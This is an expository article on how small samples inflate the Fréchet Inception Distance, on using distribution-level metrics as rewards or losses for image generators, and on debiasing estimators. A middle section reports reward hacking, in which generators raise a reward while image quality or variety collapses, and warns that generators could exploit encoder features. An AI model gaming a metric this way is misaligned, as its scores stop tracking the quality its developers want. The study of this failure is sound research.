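# Sample-size bias in distribution-level image metrics, and their use as training rewards

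## Scores for sets of images, and how a score becomes a reward

An image generator is a neural network that turns random noise, often together with a class label or a text prompt, into a picture. Researchers train it on real images and want each picture to look real and the pictures as a group to vary as much as real ones do. Distribution-level image metrics measure both by comparing a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. For most of its history, researchers used the FID to rank finished generators. More recently, they have begun to train generators on it, either as a reward in reinforcement learning or as a loss, the quantity that training reduces.

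### What one image cannot show

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) treats quality and variation as separate goals. A single image gives information only about quality. Suppose a generator should produce a hundred breeds of dog but always returns the same flawless beagle. Every image passes any test that takes images one at a time, and the fault appears only when several are compared. This fault is usually called mode collapse, which Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, defines as output from only a few modes (roughly, clusters) of the distribution that the generator should match. Borji adds that people inspecting samples by eye can judge quality directly but can't judge diversity well.

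The same gap causes problems in training. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator. If the discriminator processes each image separately, it gives the generator no signal to make its outputs differ from one another, so they all move towards whatever point the discriminator currently rates as most realistic. Salimans and colleagues therefore let the discriminator compare the images within a batch. Their argument also applies outside GANs, to any training signal that rates images one by one.

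### The Fréchet Inception Distance, step by step

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel et al., 2017) introduced the FID. The computation starts with a frozen copy of Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each image passes through the network up to the last pooling layer, which outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers, called the image's features. A network used this way is called a feature extractor, or encoder.

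The next step condenses each set of vectors into two summaries. One is the mean, a vector holding the average of every feature. The other is the covariance matrix, with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the remaining entries record how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. Heusel and colleagues computed the summaries of the real data from the whole training set and those of the generator from 50,000 generated images, a number that became the convention (hence "FID-50K"). With $m$ and $C$ for the generated mean and covariance, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones, the score is

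$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. In the second, $(C\,C_w)^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $C\,C_w$ when multiplied by itself, and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the entries on the diagonal. This second term is zero when the covariances are equal. The sum of the two terms is the squared Fréchet distance, also known as the Wasserstein-2 distance, between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with those means and covariances. Lower is better. The formula also works with encoders other than Inception, and the result is then called the Fréchet distance (FD).

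Suppose the images are described by two uncorrelated features. The real images have mean (3, 5) and variances 4 and 1, and a generator's images have mean (3, 4) and variances 1 and 1. The means differ by 1 in the second feature, so the first term is 1. The covariance matrices have traces 5 and 2, and the square root of their product has diagonal entries 2 and 1, so the second term is 5 + 2 − 2 × 3 = 1. The distance is therefore 1 + 1 = 2. When the features are uncorrelated, as here, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between the standard deviations.

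A collapsed generator might instead give every image features at (3, 5), the centre of the real data. The first term is then zero. The generated variances are also zero, so the second term equals the total real variance, and the distance is 5. This set scores worse than the flawed but varied one, even though its repeated image is as typical as possible.

The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrices also affect the distance. If two real features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the generator matches both means and variances but produces uncorrelated features, the distance is about 0.42. Comparing each feature separately would give a distance of 0.

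The formula uses only the means and covariances of the features. Heusel and colleagues stopped there for practical reasons, and they assumed a Gaussian because it is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance. Inception features are not actually Gaussian. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that the features are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. An FID of zero therefore means only that the means and covariances are equal, and the distributions can still differ. For example, suppose a single feature equals −1 for half of the real images and +1 for the other half, while the generated values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The Fréchet distance is then zero, although most generated values lie where no real image does.

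Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities in six ways, including blur, noise, black rectangles and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. The FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, which is good evidence for using it to measure ordinary faults. However, they chose the damage without regard to the score, whereas a generator trained on the score changes in whatever way lowers it.

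### Other scores for sets

The FID had a predecessor in the Inception Score of Salimans and colleagues. Inception assigns each generated image a probability $p(y\mid x)$ for every class $y$, and the score is

$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\, p(y)\right)\right),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and $p(y)$ is the average over all images. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images spread over many classes. Real images do not enter into it at all. A generator that has memorised one example per ImageNet class does well on it, as Borji notes. Salimans and colleagues also mention, almost in passing, that a closely related objective had served them less well for training than the score did for evaluation.

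*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced precision and recall as two separate scores for generators, on the grounds that one-dimensional scores cannot distinguish different kinds of failure. In the later version by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real images in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones. They estimate each region by drawing a sphere around every feature vector, with a radius equal to the distance to that vector's third-nearest neighbour.

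They then compared four versions of StyleGAN, a generator of faces. Two had almost the same FID, although one produced good faces with limited variety and the other produced varied faces, nearly all of them broken. Their precision scores were clearly different. A low FID can reflect realistic images, varied images or something in between, and in these experiments FID tended to favour variety.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not assume that the features are Gaussian. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two feature vectors. The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs of generated images, plus the average between pairs of real images, minus twice the average between generated and real images. Bińkowski and colleagues applied it to Inception features and called it the Kernel Inception Distance. Their kernel is a cubic polynomial, so the score also reflects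 skewness, the third moment.

### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning can use any of these numbers as a reward, because it needs only a score for what the model has produced. The common method for image generators is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning in language models. It is a policy-gradient method. A "policy" is a model that makes random choices, and policy-gradient methods raise the probability of choices that turned out well.

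*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the recipe to flow-matching models, which turn pure noise into a picture in small steps. These steps are normally deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. A policy gradient needs randomness, both to produce alternatives to compare and to assign each one a probability. *Flow-GRPO* therefore adds fresh noise at every step and corrects the step so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step is then a draw from a Gaussian, so its probability can be calculated with a simple formula.

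One update runs as follows. For a single prompt the model generates a group of $G$ pictures; Liu and colleagues use 24. A reward function scores each finished picture. The method then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A^i = \frac{R^i - \mathrm{mean}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}{\mathrm{std}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}.$$

The result is the picture's advantage. Four pictures with rewards 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The average serves as a baseline. Without it, a prompt for which every picture scores well would push up the probability of all of them, the worst included. Finally the model's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

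$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A^i\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\left(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t, c\right),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $T$ the number of steps and $x^i_t$ the unfinished picture $i$ at step $t$. Steps that led to the picture with reward 6 become likelier, and steps that led to the picture with reward 2 become less likely. The full method also limits how far a probability can move in one update, and it adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, which keeps the new model close to the old one.

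The gradient in this expression passes through the model's probabilities but not through the reward, so the reward can be any procedure that returns a number. For pictures of signs with writing on them, Liu and colleagues count the single-character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text. GRPO can use this count even though it has no useful gradient with respect to the pixels.

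Unlike a reward, a loss must be differentiable at every step, because training differentiates the score back through the encoder to each pixel and from there to the generator's weights. This gives a direction of improvement for every pixel in each image, whereas a reward gives only one number. The Fréchet distance can be used as either a loss or a reward. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that every term in it is differentiable and use it as a loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use the negative of the FID as a reward.

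GRPO cannot use a set's score directly. If 50,000 images share one FID, each image's score equals the average, so subtracting the baseline leaves zero for every image and the model has nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues similarly call such feedback too sparse to guide optimisation. Using the FID as a reward therefore requires first working out how much each image, or each small group of images, contributed to it.

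### Reward hacking

Training raises the reward the designers defined, which may not capture what they wanted. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve. For image models, Liu and colleagues describe it as a rise in reward while quality or diversity declines.

Their experiments contain both kinds. With a reward for getting the number, colour and position of objects right, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, but without the KL penalty an automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, accuracy was the same and the rating fell only to 4.01. In another run the reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences that scores each image by itself. Without the penalty, quality held up but variety collapsed. The pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Salimans and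 colleagues had described this failure in GANs nine years earlier.

Li and colleagues trained a generator of ImageNet pictures on ImageReward, another per-image model of human preferences, until the reward stopped rising. The FID rose from 8.30 to 34.26, and the pictures lost their variety and acquired odd rainbow patterns. Training on the FID instead lowered it to 5.77. That fall proves little by itself, because the generator was trained to lower the FID, but the Fréchet distance in the features of a second network, which was not used in training, also fell. The comparison supports the case for distribution-level rewards, which penalise lost variety directly. These rewards can still be hacked, because a generator can match the means and covariances of a feature space without improving the pictures.

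The first of two difficulties in training on such a score is that training batches are too small. The FID is conventionally computed on 50,000 generated images, while a typical training batch has between 64 and 1,024, according to Yang and colleagues. Estimating the Inception covariance matrix reliably takes far more than 2,048 images, and a small sample also inflates the score on average. Differentiating through 50,000 images at every step would solve the problem, but few laboratories could afford the compute.

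The other difficulty is that the score depends on images only through the features of one network. Two pictures with identical features count as the same picture, however different they look to a person, and changing the encoder can reverse the ranking of two generators. Discussing generators that minimise an MMD on fixed features, Bińkowski and colleagues warned in 2018 that such features are easy to trick with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. A generator that was not trained against the encoder rarely produces such images, but thousands of updates that all lower the same score may well lead a generator towards them.

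## Why small samples inflate the FID

The means and covariances in the FID formula describe everything a generator could produce, but researchers only have a sample. They compute the mean and covariance of $n$ generated images and put them into the formula as if they were the true values. The result, called the plug-in estimate, is too high on average. The sample-size bias is the estimate's average at a given $n$ minus its value for an infinite sample.

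A perfect generator has a true FID of zero, but the mean and covariance of any finite sample of its images are slightly off. Because the FID is a squared distance and cannot be negative, these errors can only raise the score. An imperfect generator may score below its true FID on a particular sample, but its average score is still above it.

The real images matter less here because their statistics usually come from a whole training set, which researchers process once and reuse. The calculations below therefore treat those statistics as fixed. If they also came from a fresh sample of $n$ images, the leading bias for a perfect generator would double.

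### Errors in the mean and in the covariance

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the generated features and $d$ the number of features, which is 2,048 for Inception. If a feature has variance $v$, its average over $n$ images has an expected squared error of $v/n$. These squared errors add up across features, raising the first term of the FID by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$ on average.

Errors in the covariance usually add far more. The sample covariance is correct on average if one divides by $n-1$. The bias comes from the matrix square root. This function is concave (its curve bends downwards), so the average of the roots is smaller than the root of the average. Suppose a single feature has a true variance of 1, and half of all samples give a variance of 0.5 while the other half give 1.5. The variances average 1, but their square roots average only 0.966. The formula subtracts twice the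 root, so a perfect generator gets an average distance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.966 = 0.068 instead of 0.

The same thing happens with matrices. We can write the sample covariance as $\Sigma^{1/2}(I+H)\,\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ holds the relative errors due to sampling. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands the distance in powers of $H$. The linear terms average to zero, so the leading bias comes from the quadratic terms.

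These squares are easiest to read after a rotation of the feature space. For any covariance matrix there are $d$ perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances along them. If the real and generated covariances are equal, the squared terms are

$$\frac14\sum_i \lambda_i H_{ii}^2 \;+\; \sum_{i<j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\,H_{ij}^2 .$$

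Here $H_{ii}$ is the relative error in the variance along direction $i$. The entry $H_{ij}$ is, to a close approximation, a spurious correlation: the sample has it although directions $i$ and $j$ are truly uncorrelated. For Gaussian features, $H_{ii}^2$ averages $2/(n-1)$ and $H_{ij}^2$ averages $1/(n-1)$. Substituting these values, treating $n-1$ as $n$ and adding the error from the mean gives

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac1n\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \frac14\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \frac12\sum_{i,j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\right],$$

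where the last sum runs over all pairs, including $i=j$. The remaining terms shrink at least as fast as $1/n^2$.

If the real covariance $A$ differs from the generated covariance $B$, the first trace in the formula becomes that of $B$, and $(B^{1/2}AB^{1/2})^{1/2}$, a kind of geometric mean of the two matrices, replaces $\Sigma$ in the other two terms. If the features are not Gaussian, the leading bias is still proportional to $1/n$, but the averages of $H_{ii}^2$ and $H_{ij}^2$ can differ from their Gaussian values.

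### A perfect generator with an FID of 21

Suppose the real and generated distributions are identical, with 2,048 uncorrelated Gaussian features that each have variance 1. This is the isotropic case, in which the variance is the same in every direction. With 50,000 images the three sources contribute as follows:

- Errors in the mean add 2,048 / 50,000, or about 0.04.
- Errors in the variances add 2,048 × ¼ × 2 / 50,000, or about 0.02.
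- Spurious correlations add ½ × 1 / 50,000 for each pair of features. There are 2,096,128 pairs, so they add about 20.96.

The total is about 21, although the true FID is 0. A typical spurious correlation in this sample is only about 0.0045, but there are two million of them, and their squares all add to the score. In general, the isotropic bias is $d(d+5)/(4n)$, or roughly $d^2/(4n)$. With 10,000 images this gives 105, and the next term of the expansion raises it to 108.

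Chen and colleagues measured this bias in an experiment with 100,000 samples in 5,000 isotropic dimensions. The true distance was 5, and the means were known to be zero, so only the covariance could cause bias. Over 50 repetitions the plug-in estimate averaged 37.86, which is 32.86 too high. The leading term above predicts an excess of 32.65, and adding the next term gives 32.86.

### Why Inception features have a smaller bias

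On real images, the bias at 50,000 samples is below 21 because real features vary much more in some directions than in others. Each pair of directions contributes $\lambda_i\lambda_j/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is never larger than the smaller of the two eigenvalues, so any pair that includes a direction with almost no variance adds almost nothing. For a given total variance, the bias is largest in the isotropic case, where all eigenvalues are equal.

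If the total variance stays at 2,048 and the sample at 50,000 images, but the eigenvalues fall in proportion to $1/i$, so that the tenth is a tenth of the first, the bias drops from 21 to about 7. If they fall as $1/i^2$, it drops to about 0.2.

Networks of this kind do produce falling eigenvalues. *Learning Efficient Coding of Natural Images with Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (2023) reports the eigenvalues of 2,048-dimensional features that several networks other than Inception produced for ImageNet validation images. For every network, the first 2,000 eigenvalues roughly followed a power law, like the two examples above, and a straight line fitted them on logarithmic axes with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. The last few eigenvalues fell faster.

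Chen and colleagues measured the bias for Inception features using seven trained ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. They compared plug-in estimates from 10,000 to 50,000 images with a reference value for each generator. The true FID is unknown, so the reference was an estimate from 300,000 images by a method that removes most of the bias. The table shows their results beside the isotropic example.

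| Generated images | Bias in the isotropic example | Average error measured on Inception features |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 108 | 3.59 |
| 20,000 | 53 | 1.72 |
| 30,000 | 35 | 1.11 |
| 40,000 | 26 | 0.80 |
| 50,000 | 21 | 0.63 |

The values in both columns fall roughly as $1/n$. The measured errors are about thirty times smaller, but the eigenvalues may not explain all of that difference. The Fréchet distance also depends on the scale of the features (doubling every variance doubles the bias), and Inception features do not have variance 1.

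An error of 0.63 is still large for this purpose, since good generators often have single-digit FIDs. The error also shrinks slowly, and the plug-in estimate from 300,000 images was still about 0.12 above the reference. With other encoders, the error at 50,000 images was 6.94 for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and 0.23 for CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions.

Bińkowski and colleagues found the same inflation when comparing real images with real images. They computed the FID between the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. Both sets come from the same source, so the true distance should be close to zero. With 10,000 images, the estimate was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew.

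### Why a fixed sample size does not make comparisons fair

Two generators can have different biases at the same sample size because the formula contains the generator's own covariance. Evaluating every generator on 50,000 images therefore may not rank them correctly, although it would if the bias raised every score by the same amount.

Sample-size bias can reverse the ranking of two generators even when the FID is computed on a single feature. Bińkowski and colleagues compare a perfect generator, whose feature has a standard deviation of 1, with a slightly worse one, whose standard deviation is $1 - 1/n$ and whose true FID is $1/n^2$. They prove that for samples of size $n$ the worse generator gets the better score on average. With ten images, the true values are 0 for the perfect generator and 0.01 for the other, while the average estimates are 0.155 and 0.140. Images that vary less also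 have less sampling noise, and in this case the reduction in noise lowers the average estimate by more than the generator's error raises it.

Their larger example uses 2,048 features and the conventional 50,000 samples. They drew the features from Gaussian distributions and set negative values to zero, which imitates Inception features reasonably well. Model 1 had independent features with the wrong mean and too little variance. Model 2 had features with the right underlying mean but too much variance and random correlations. The true distances were 1123.0 for model 1 and 1114.8 for model 2, so model 2 was better. The estimates were as follows.

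| Samples | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower (better) score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1133.7 | 1136.2 | Model 1 |
| 100,000 | 1128.0 | 1126.4 | Model 2 |
| Infinite | 1123.0 | 1114.8 | Model 2 |

At 50,000 samples the bias was 10.7 for model 1 and 21.4 for model 2, a difference larger than the true gap of 8.2. In 100 evaluations, model 1's highest score was below model 2's lowest, so every evaluation ranked the models in the wrong order. At 100,000 samples the order was correct in all 100 trials. The bias formula also works well here, even though the features are not Gaussian. For model 1, whose features are independent and have equal variances, it predicts 10.7, which matches the measured bias.

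These distances are far higher than those of any good image generator, and the authors chose the distributions to make the point. Evidence from trained generators came from Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*. They start from a general fact about smooth functions. If $\hat I$ is an average over $N$ samples with true value $I$, and $G$ is a smooth function, then

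$$\mathbb{E}\left[G(\hat I)\right] = G(I) + \frac{K}{N} + O\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\right),$$

where $K$ is half the curvature of $G$ multiplied by the variance of a single sample. The FID is a smooth function of averages over generated images. The variance depends on which images the generator makes, and so $K$ does too.

Chong and Forsyth then plotted the FID against $1/N$ for several image generators. The points fell on straight lines, as the equation predicts, but the slopes were very different. These generators produced different kinds of picture, including faces and ImageNet objects, so there was no reason to rank them against each other. A more relevant test used two copies of DCGAN, an early GAN, with the same architecture but separate training runs. The first copy had the lower FID at one sample size, the two were about equal at another, and the second had the lower FID at a third.

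The later measurements suggest that FIDs computed from equal, finite samples can reliably compare good generators trained on the same data, although Chong and Forsyth conclude that no finite-sample comparison is reliable. Across the seven ImageNet generators of Chen and colleagues, the error averaged 0.63 at 50,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 3.59 at 10,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.13. These models all imitate the same photographs well, so their covariances are probably similar, and most of the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Among generators like these, a lead of 0.5 at 50,000 images would remain after the bias was removed, while a lead of 0.05 might not. The bias is more likely to distort a comparison when one generator is much weaker or much less varied than the other, and a score from 10,000 images can't be meaningfully compared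 with one from 50,000 without a correction.

Other scores are also biased in small samples. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) found that a version of the distance for comparing sets of music clips fell as the sample grew, at a rate that depended on both the music generator and the audio encoder. The Inception Score is biased in the opposite direction. It rises with the entropy, or evenness, of the average class probabilities, and because entropy is concave, small samples make the score too low on average. A higher Inception Score is better, so this bias also makes generators look worse than they are. Chong and Forsyth show that the size of the bias again depends on the generator.

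### Bias, variance and the number of images needed

Bias is the average error of an estimate. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. Researchers can see the variance by generating new images and computing the score again, but this doesn't reveal the bias, which is the same each time.

Averaging repeated scores does not remove the bias either. In the isotropic example, ten separate FIDs from 10,000 images each would average about 108, while a single FID from all 100,000 images would be about 10.5.

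The FID's variance is small even where its bias is large. The standard deviation of the FID-50K over 50 runs was between 0.04 and 0.06 for each of the five generators Chong and Forsyth tested. At this sample size, Chen and colleagues measured a bias about ten times as large as the margin in a reported score of 9.94 ± 0.06. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the estimates varied by less than 0.5, but their average was about 8 too high. Bińkowski and colleagues warn that such small variation can mislead researchers into thinking they have found the true value.

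The two quantities differ so much because the bias is a sum of two million small squared correlations. Each one is unpredictable, but their sum hardly changes between samples. Chen and colleagues show that if no direction has a variance above 1, the variance of the squared and higher terms together is at most $4/(n-1)$ times their average. In the isotropic example with 50,000 images, that average is about 21, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.04.

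Their main theorem on the plug-in estimate gives the general rates. It assumes Gaussian features and known real statistics. It also fixes the scale, because the distance grows with the size of the features: no direction may have a variance above 1, and the two means may be at most 1 apart. Up to constant factors, the bias and variance are then at most

$$\text{bias} \lesssim \frac{d^2}{n}, \qquad \text{variance} \lesssim \frac{d}{n} + \frac{d^2}{n^2}.$$

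On the order of $d/\varepsilon^2 + d^2/\varepsilon$ images are therefore enough to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ with reasonable probability. The first term controls the variance and the second controls the bias. For a fixed error and a large number of features $d$, the bias term dominates, so this number grows as $d^2$.

For an isotropic family of distributions, Chen and colleagues show that the bias is of order $d^2/n$ once $n$ is large enough compared with $d$, so a better proof could not lower the rate. No one had proved this before 2026, although Chong and Forsyth had already found the $1/n$ dependence.

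For Inception, $d^2$ is about 4.2 million, but this is a worst-case rate without its constant, so it isn't a recommended sample size. In the isotropic example, the bias falls to 1 at about 1.05 million images. For the seven ImageNet generators, it fell to 1 between 30,000 and 40,000 images. If the $1/n$ trend continues, an error of 0.1 would take roughly 300,000 images per generator. Estimating and subtracting the bias can reach that accuracy with far fewer images.

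### Fewer images than features

All of these formulas require $n$ to be larger than $d$, preferably several times larger. When $n \le d$, the sample covariance is wrong in a more basic way, because it has zero variance in some directions. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) writes it as a product $CC^{\top}$, where each column of $C$ is one image's features minus the average, divided by $\sqrt{n-1}$. The columns add up to zero, so at most $n-1$ of them are independent, and the covariance matrix has rank at most $n-1$.

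With 64 images and 2,048 features, at least 1,985 directions have a sample variance of zero, however varied the generator's images are. The sample's total variance still equals the generator's on average, so the remaining 63 directions contain all of it. In the isotropic example, each has a variance of about 32 instead of 1.

At this sample size, a direct calculation gives a plug-in distance of about 3,400 for a perfect generator. The leading formula would put the bias at about 16,400, but the errors in $H$ are too large for the expansion to apply. A collapsed generator that always returns one image with exactly average features would score 2,048, the total real variance, so the estimate ranks it above the perfect generator. In the isotropic case, this misranking continues until the sample reaches about 550 images. With falling eigenvalues, as in real features, it should end at a smaller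 sample size.

Typical training batches hold fewer than 2,048 images, the number of dimensions in the Inception features, so a covariance computed from any one batch lacks full rank.

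## Estimators that reduce or avoid the bias

Researchers can correct the FID estimate for sample-size bias, as FID∞, VALE and RTD do, or replace the Fréchet distance with a score that small samples distort less. Among the replacements, the kernel distances KID and CMMD have no sample-size bias, and the Monge Inception Distance has some but works with fewer images.

### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

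The leading term of the bias is proportional to $1/n$, so a plot of the FID against $1/n$ is close to a straight line. The line's value at $1/n = 0$ estimates the score for an infinite sample, which Chong and Forsyth call FID∞. They generate one pool of 50,000 images, compute the FID on 15 random subsets of different sizes, fit a line by least squares and read off its value at zero. They fit the slope separately for each generator, so it doesn't matter that the slopes differ.

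Chen and colleagues analyse a version with only two points. Split $N$ images into groups of $N/3$ and $2N/3$, compute the FID of each, and subtract the smaller group's score from twice the larger group's score. If $F$ is the true FID and the bias is $a/n$, the average result is

$$2\left(F+\frac{3a}{2N}\right)-\left(F+\frac{3a}{N}\right)=F.$$

The $1/n$ term cancels for any value of $a$. For the seven ImageNet generators, the average plug-in error is 3.588 at 10,000 images and 1.724 at 20,000. Doubling the second and subtracting the first leaves an error of −0.14, compared with 1.107 for a plug-in estimate from all 30,000 images.

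Most of the remaining bias comes from the next term, $a_2/n^2$, which the subtraction turns into $-4.5\,a_2/N^2$. In the isotropic example with 2,048 features, 30,000 images from a perfect generator would give about −1.5, although a squared distance cannot be negative. The overshoot was much larger in the 5,000-dimensional Gaussian experiment, where FID∞ averaged −9.13 and the true distance was 5. The smallest subset in that experiment had only as many samples as dimensions, and at that size the bias does not follow $1/n$.

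Extrapolation also adds noise. If the variance of each FID is proportional to $1/n$ and the two groups are independent, the two-point estimate has nine times the variance of a plug-in estimate from all $N$ images. Drawing overlapping subsets from one pool avoids most of this added variance. For the usual 15 subsets of 5,000 to 50,000 images, Chen and colleagues calculate that the main part of the variance is about 1.34 times that of the plug-in estimate.

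Chong and Forsyth reduce the noise further by choosing the generator's random inputs from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than independent draws do. This lowered the standard deviation of FID-50K from 0.056 to 0.042 for BigGAN, an ImageNet generator, but made almost no difference for ProGAN, a face generator.

### Cancelling more of the bias

Chen and colleagues generalise FID∞ by writing the average plug-in estimate as

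$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_n] = F+\frac{a_1}{n}+\frac{a_2}{n^2}+\dots+\frac{a_k}{n^k}+\text{a smaller remainder}.$$

Two subset sizes are enough to cancel the $1/n$ term, and each additional size can cancel one more term. With subsets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 images, the weights ½, −4 and 4½ add up to 1 and cancel both the $1/n$ and $1/n^2$ terms. In the isotropic example, these weights leave an error of about 0.03, compared with −1.5 for the two-point version.

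Large weights of opposite sign also magnify the random errors in each score. Chen and colleagues' method, VALE (variance-aware linear extrapolation), limits this by fitting a curve through the scores of more subsets than it needs. Small subsets give noisier scores, so the fit weights each score in proportion to the size of its subset. In tests on ImageNet generators, this weighting reduced the typical error by 17% to 26% compared with ordinary least squares, depending on the encoder. Cancelling more terms eventually increases the error, which rose sharply beyond the fourth power of $1/n$ in the unweighted version.

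Their other method, RTD (relative Taylor debiasing), removes the cause of the bias. The plug-in estimate is biased because it squares sampling errors, and squared errors are never negative, so they don't cancel out. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0 and a batch of images gives an estimate of +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The square of the estimate is always 0.25, but the correct value is 0. The product of estimates from two independent batches is +0.25 half of the time and −0.25 the other half, so it averages to 0.

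RTD applies this idea to the whole distance, in three steps:

1. It uses part of the sample, called the pilot, to make a rough estimate of the generated covariance.
2. It expands the distance in powers of the relative difference between the true covariance and the pilot's.
3. It estimates the quadratic term from two separate batches, the cubic term from three, and so on, then adds the terms up.

The number of terms grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Chen and colleagues arrived at the strategy in conversations with GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI language model, and proved the following rates under the same assumptions as the theorem on the plug-in estimate. The rates again omit constant factors.

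| Estimator | Error with $n$ images | Images needed for error $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^2/n$ | $d/\varepsilon^2 + d^2/\varepsilon$ |
| FID∞ | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^3/n^2$ | $d/\varepsilon^2 + d^{3/2}/\varepsilon^{1/2}$ |
| VALE, cancelling $k$ terms | $\sqrt{d/n} + d^{k+2}/n^{k+1}$ | $d/\varepsilon^2 + d\,(d/\varepsilon)^{1/(k+1)}$ |
| RTD | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |

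The term $\sqrt{d/n}$ is random variation, and the other terms are bias. Chen and colleagues also prove that any estimator needs at least $d/(128\varepsilon^2)$ images to reach error $\varepsilon$ reliably in every case, so no estimator can improve on RTD by more than a constant factor. In the 5,000-dimensional experiment, RTD averaged 4.90, and the true value was 5.

### Results on ImageNet generators

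To test the estimators on real features, Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images with each of the seven generators. They used 300,000 to compute a reference value and divided the rest into five test blocks of 50,000. The table shows the average error on Inception features, where VALE cancels two terms.

| Generated images | Plug-in | FID∞ | VALE | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.6 |
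| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

VALE with 10,000 images was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. RTD was the most accurate at 50,000 but useless at 10,000, where its pilot had only 6,000 observations for 2,048 features. For Gaussian features, a pilot that small underestimates the variance in some directions by a factor of more than five, and the successive powers in the expansion grow instead of shrinking.

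The reference values also came from RTD, which could have favoured it. But RTD still had the lowest error on Inception features at 50,000 images when Chen and colleagues took the references from FID∞ or the plug-in estimate. VALE may do slightly worse on new generators, because they chose its subset sizes using other images from the same seven generators.

The corrections also reduced the error with the other encoders. At 50,000 images, the plug-in error of 6.94 on DINOv2 features fell to 1.58 with FID∞, 1.36 with RTD and 1.26 with VALE. On CLIP features, it fell from 0.23 to between 0.06 and 0.07 with all three.

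These differences matter for the best generators. One diffusion model in the test has a published FID of 0.97 but a reference value of 0.33, so most of the published score may be bias. The comparison is rough because evaluation set-ups differ. For one version of the GAN StyleGAN-XL, for example, the published score is lower than the reference value (1.51 against 1.94).

### Kernel distances, which have no bias

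None of these corrections is exactly unbiased for every distribution. Bińkowski and colleagues showed that no estimator of the FID can be, and a single feature is enough to see why. Suppose the feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. An estimator assigns a number to each possible sample of $n$ images, and a particular sample with $j$ ones has probability $p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$. The estimator's average is therefore a polynomial in $p$. If the real feature has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the true distance is

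$$(p-m)^2+\left(\sqrt{p(1-p)}-s\right)^2 .$$

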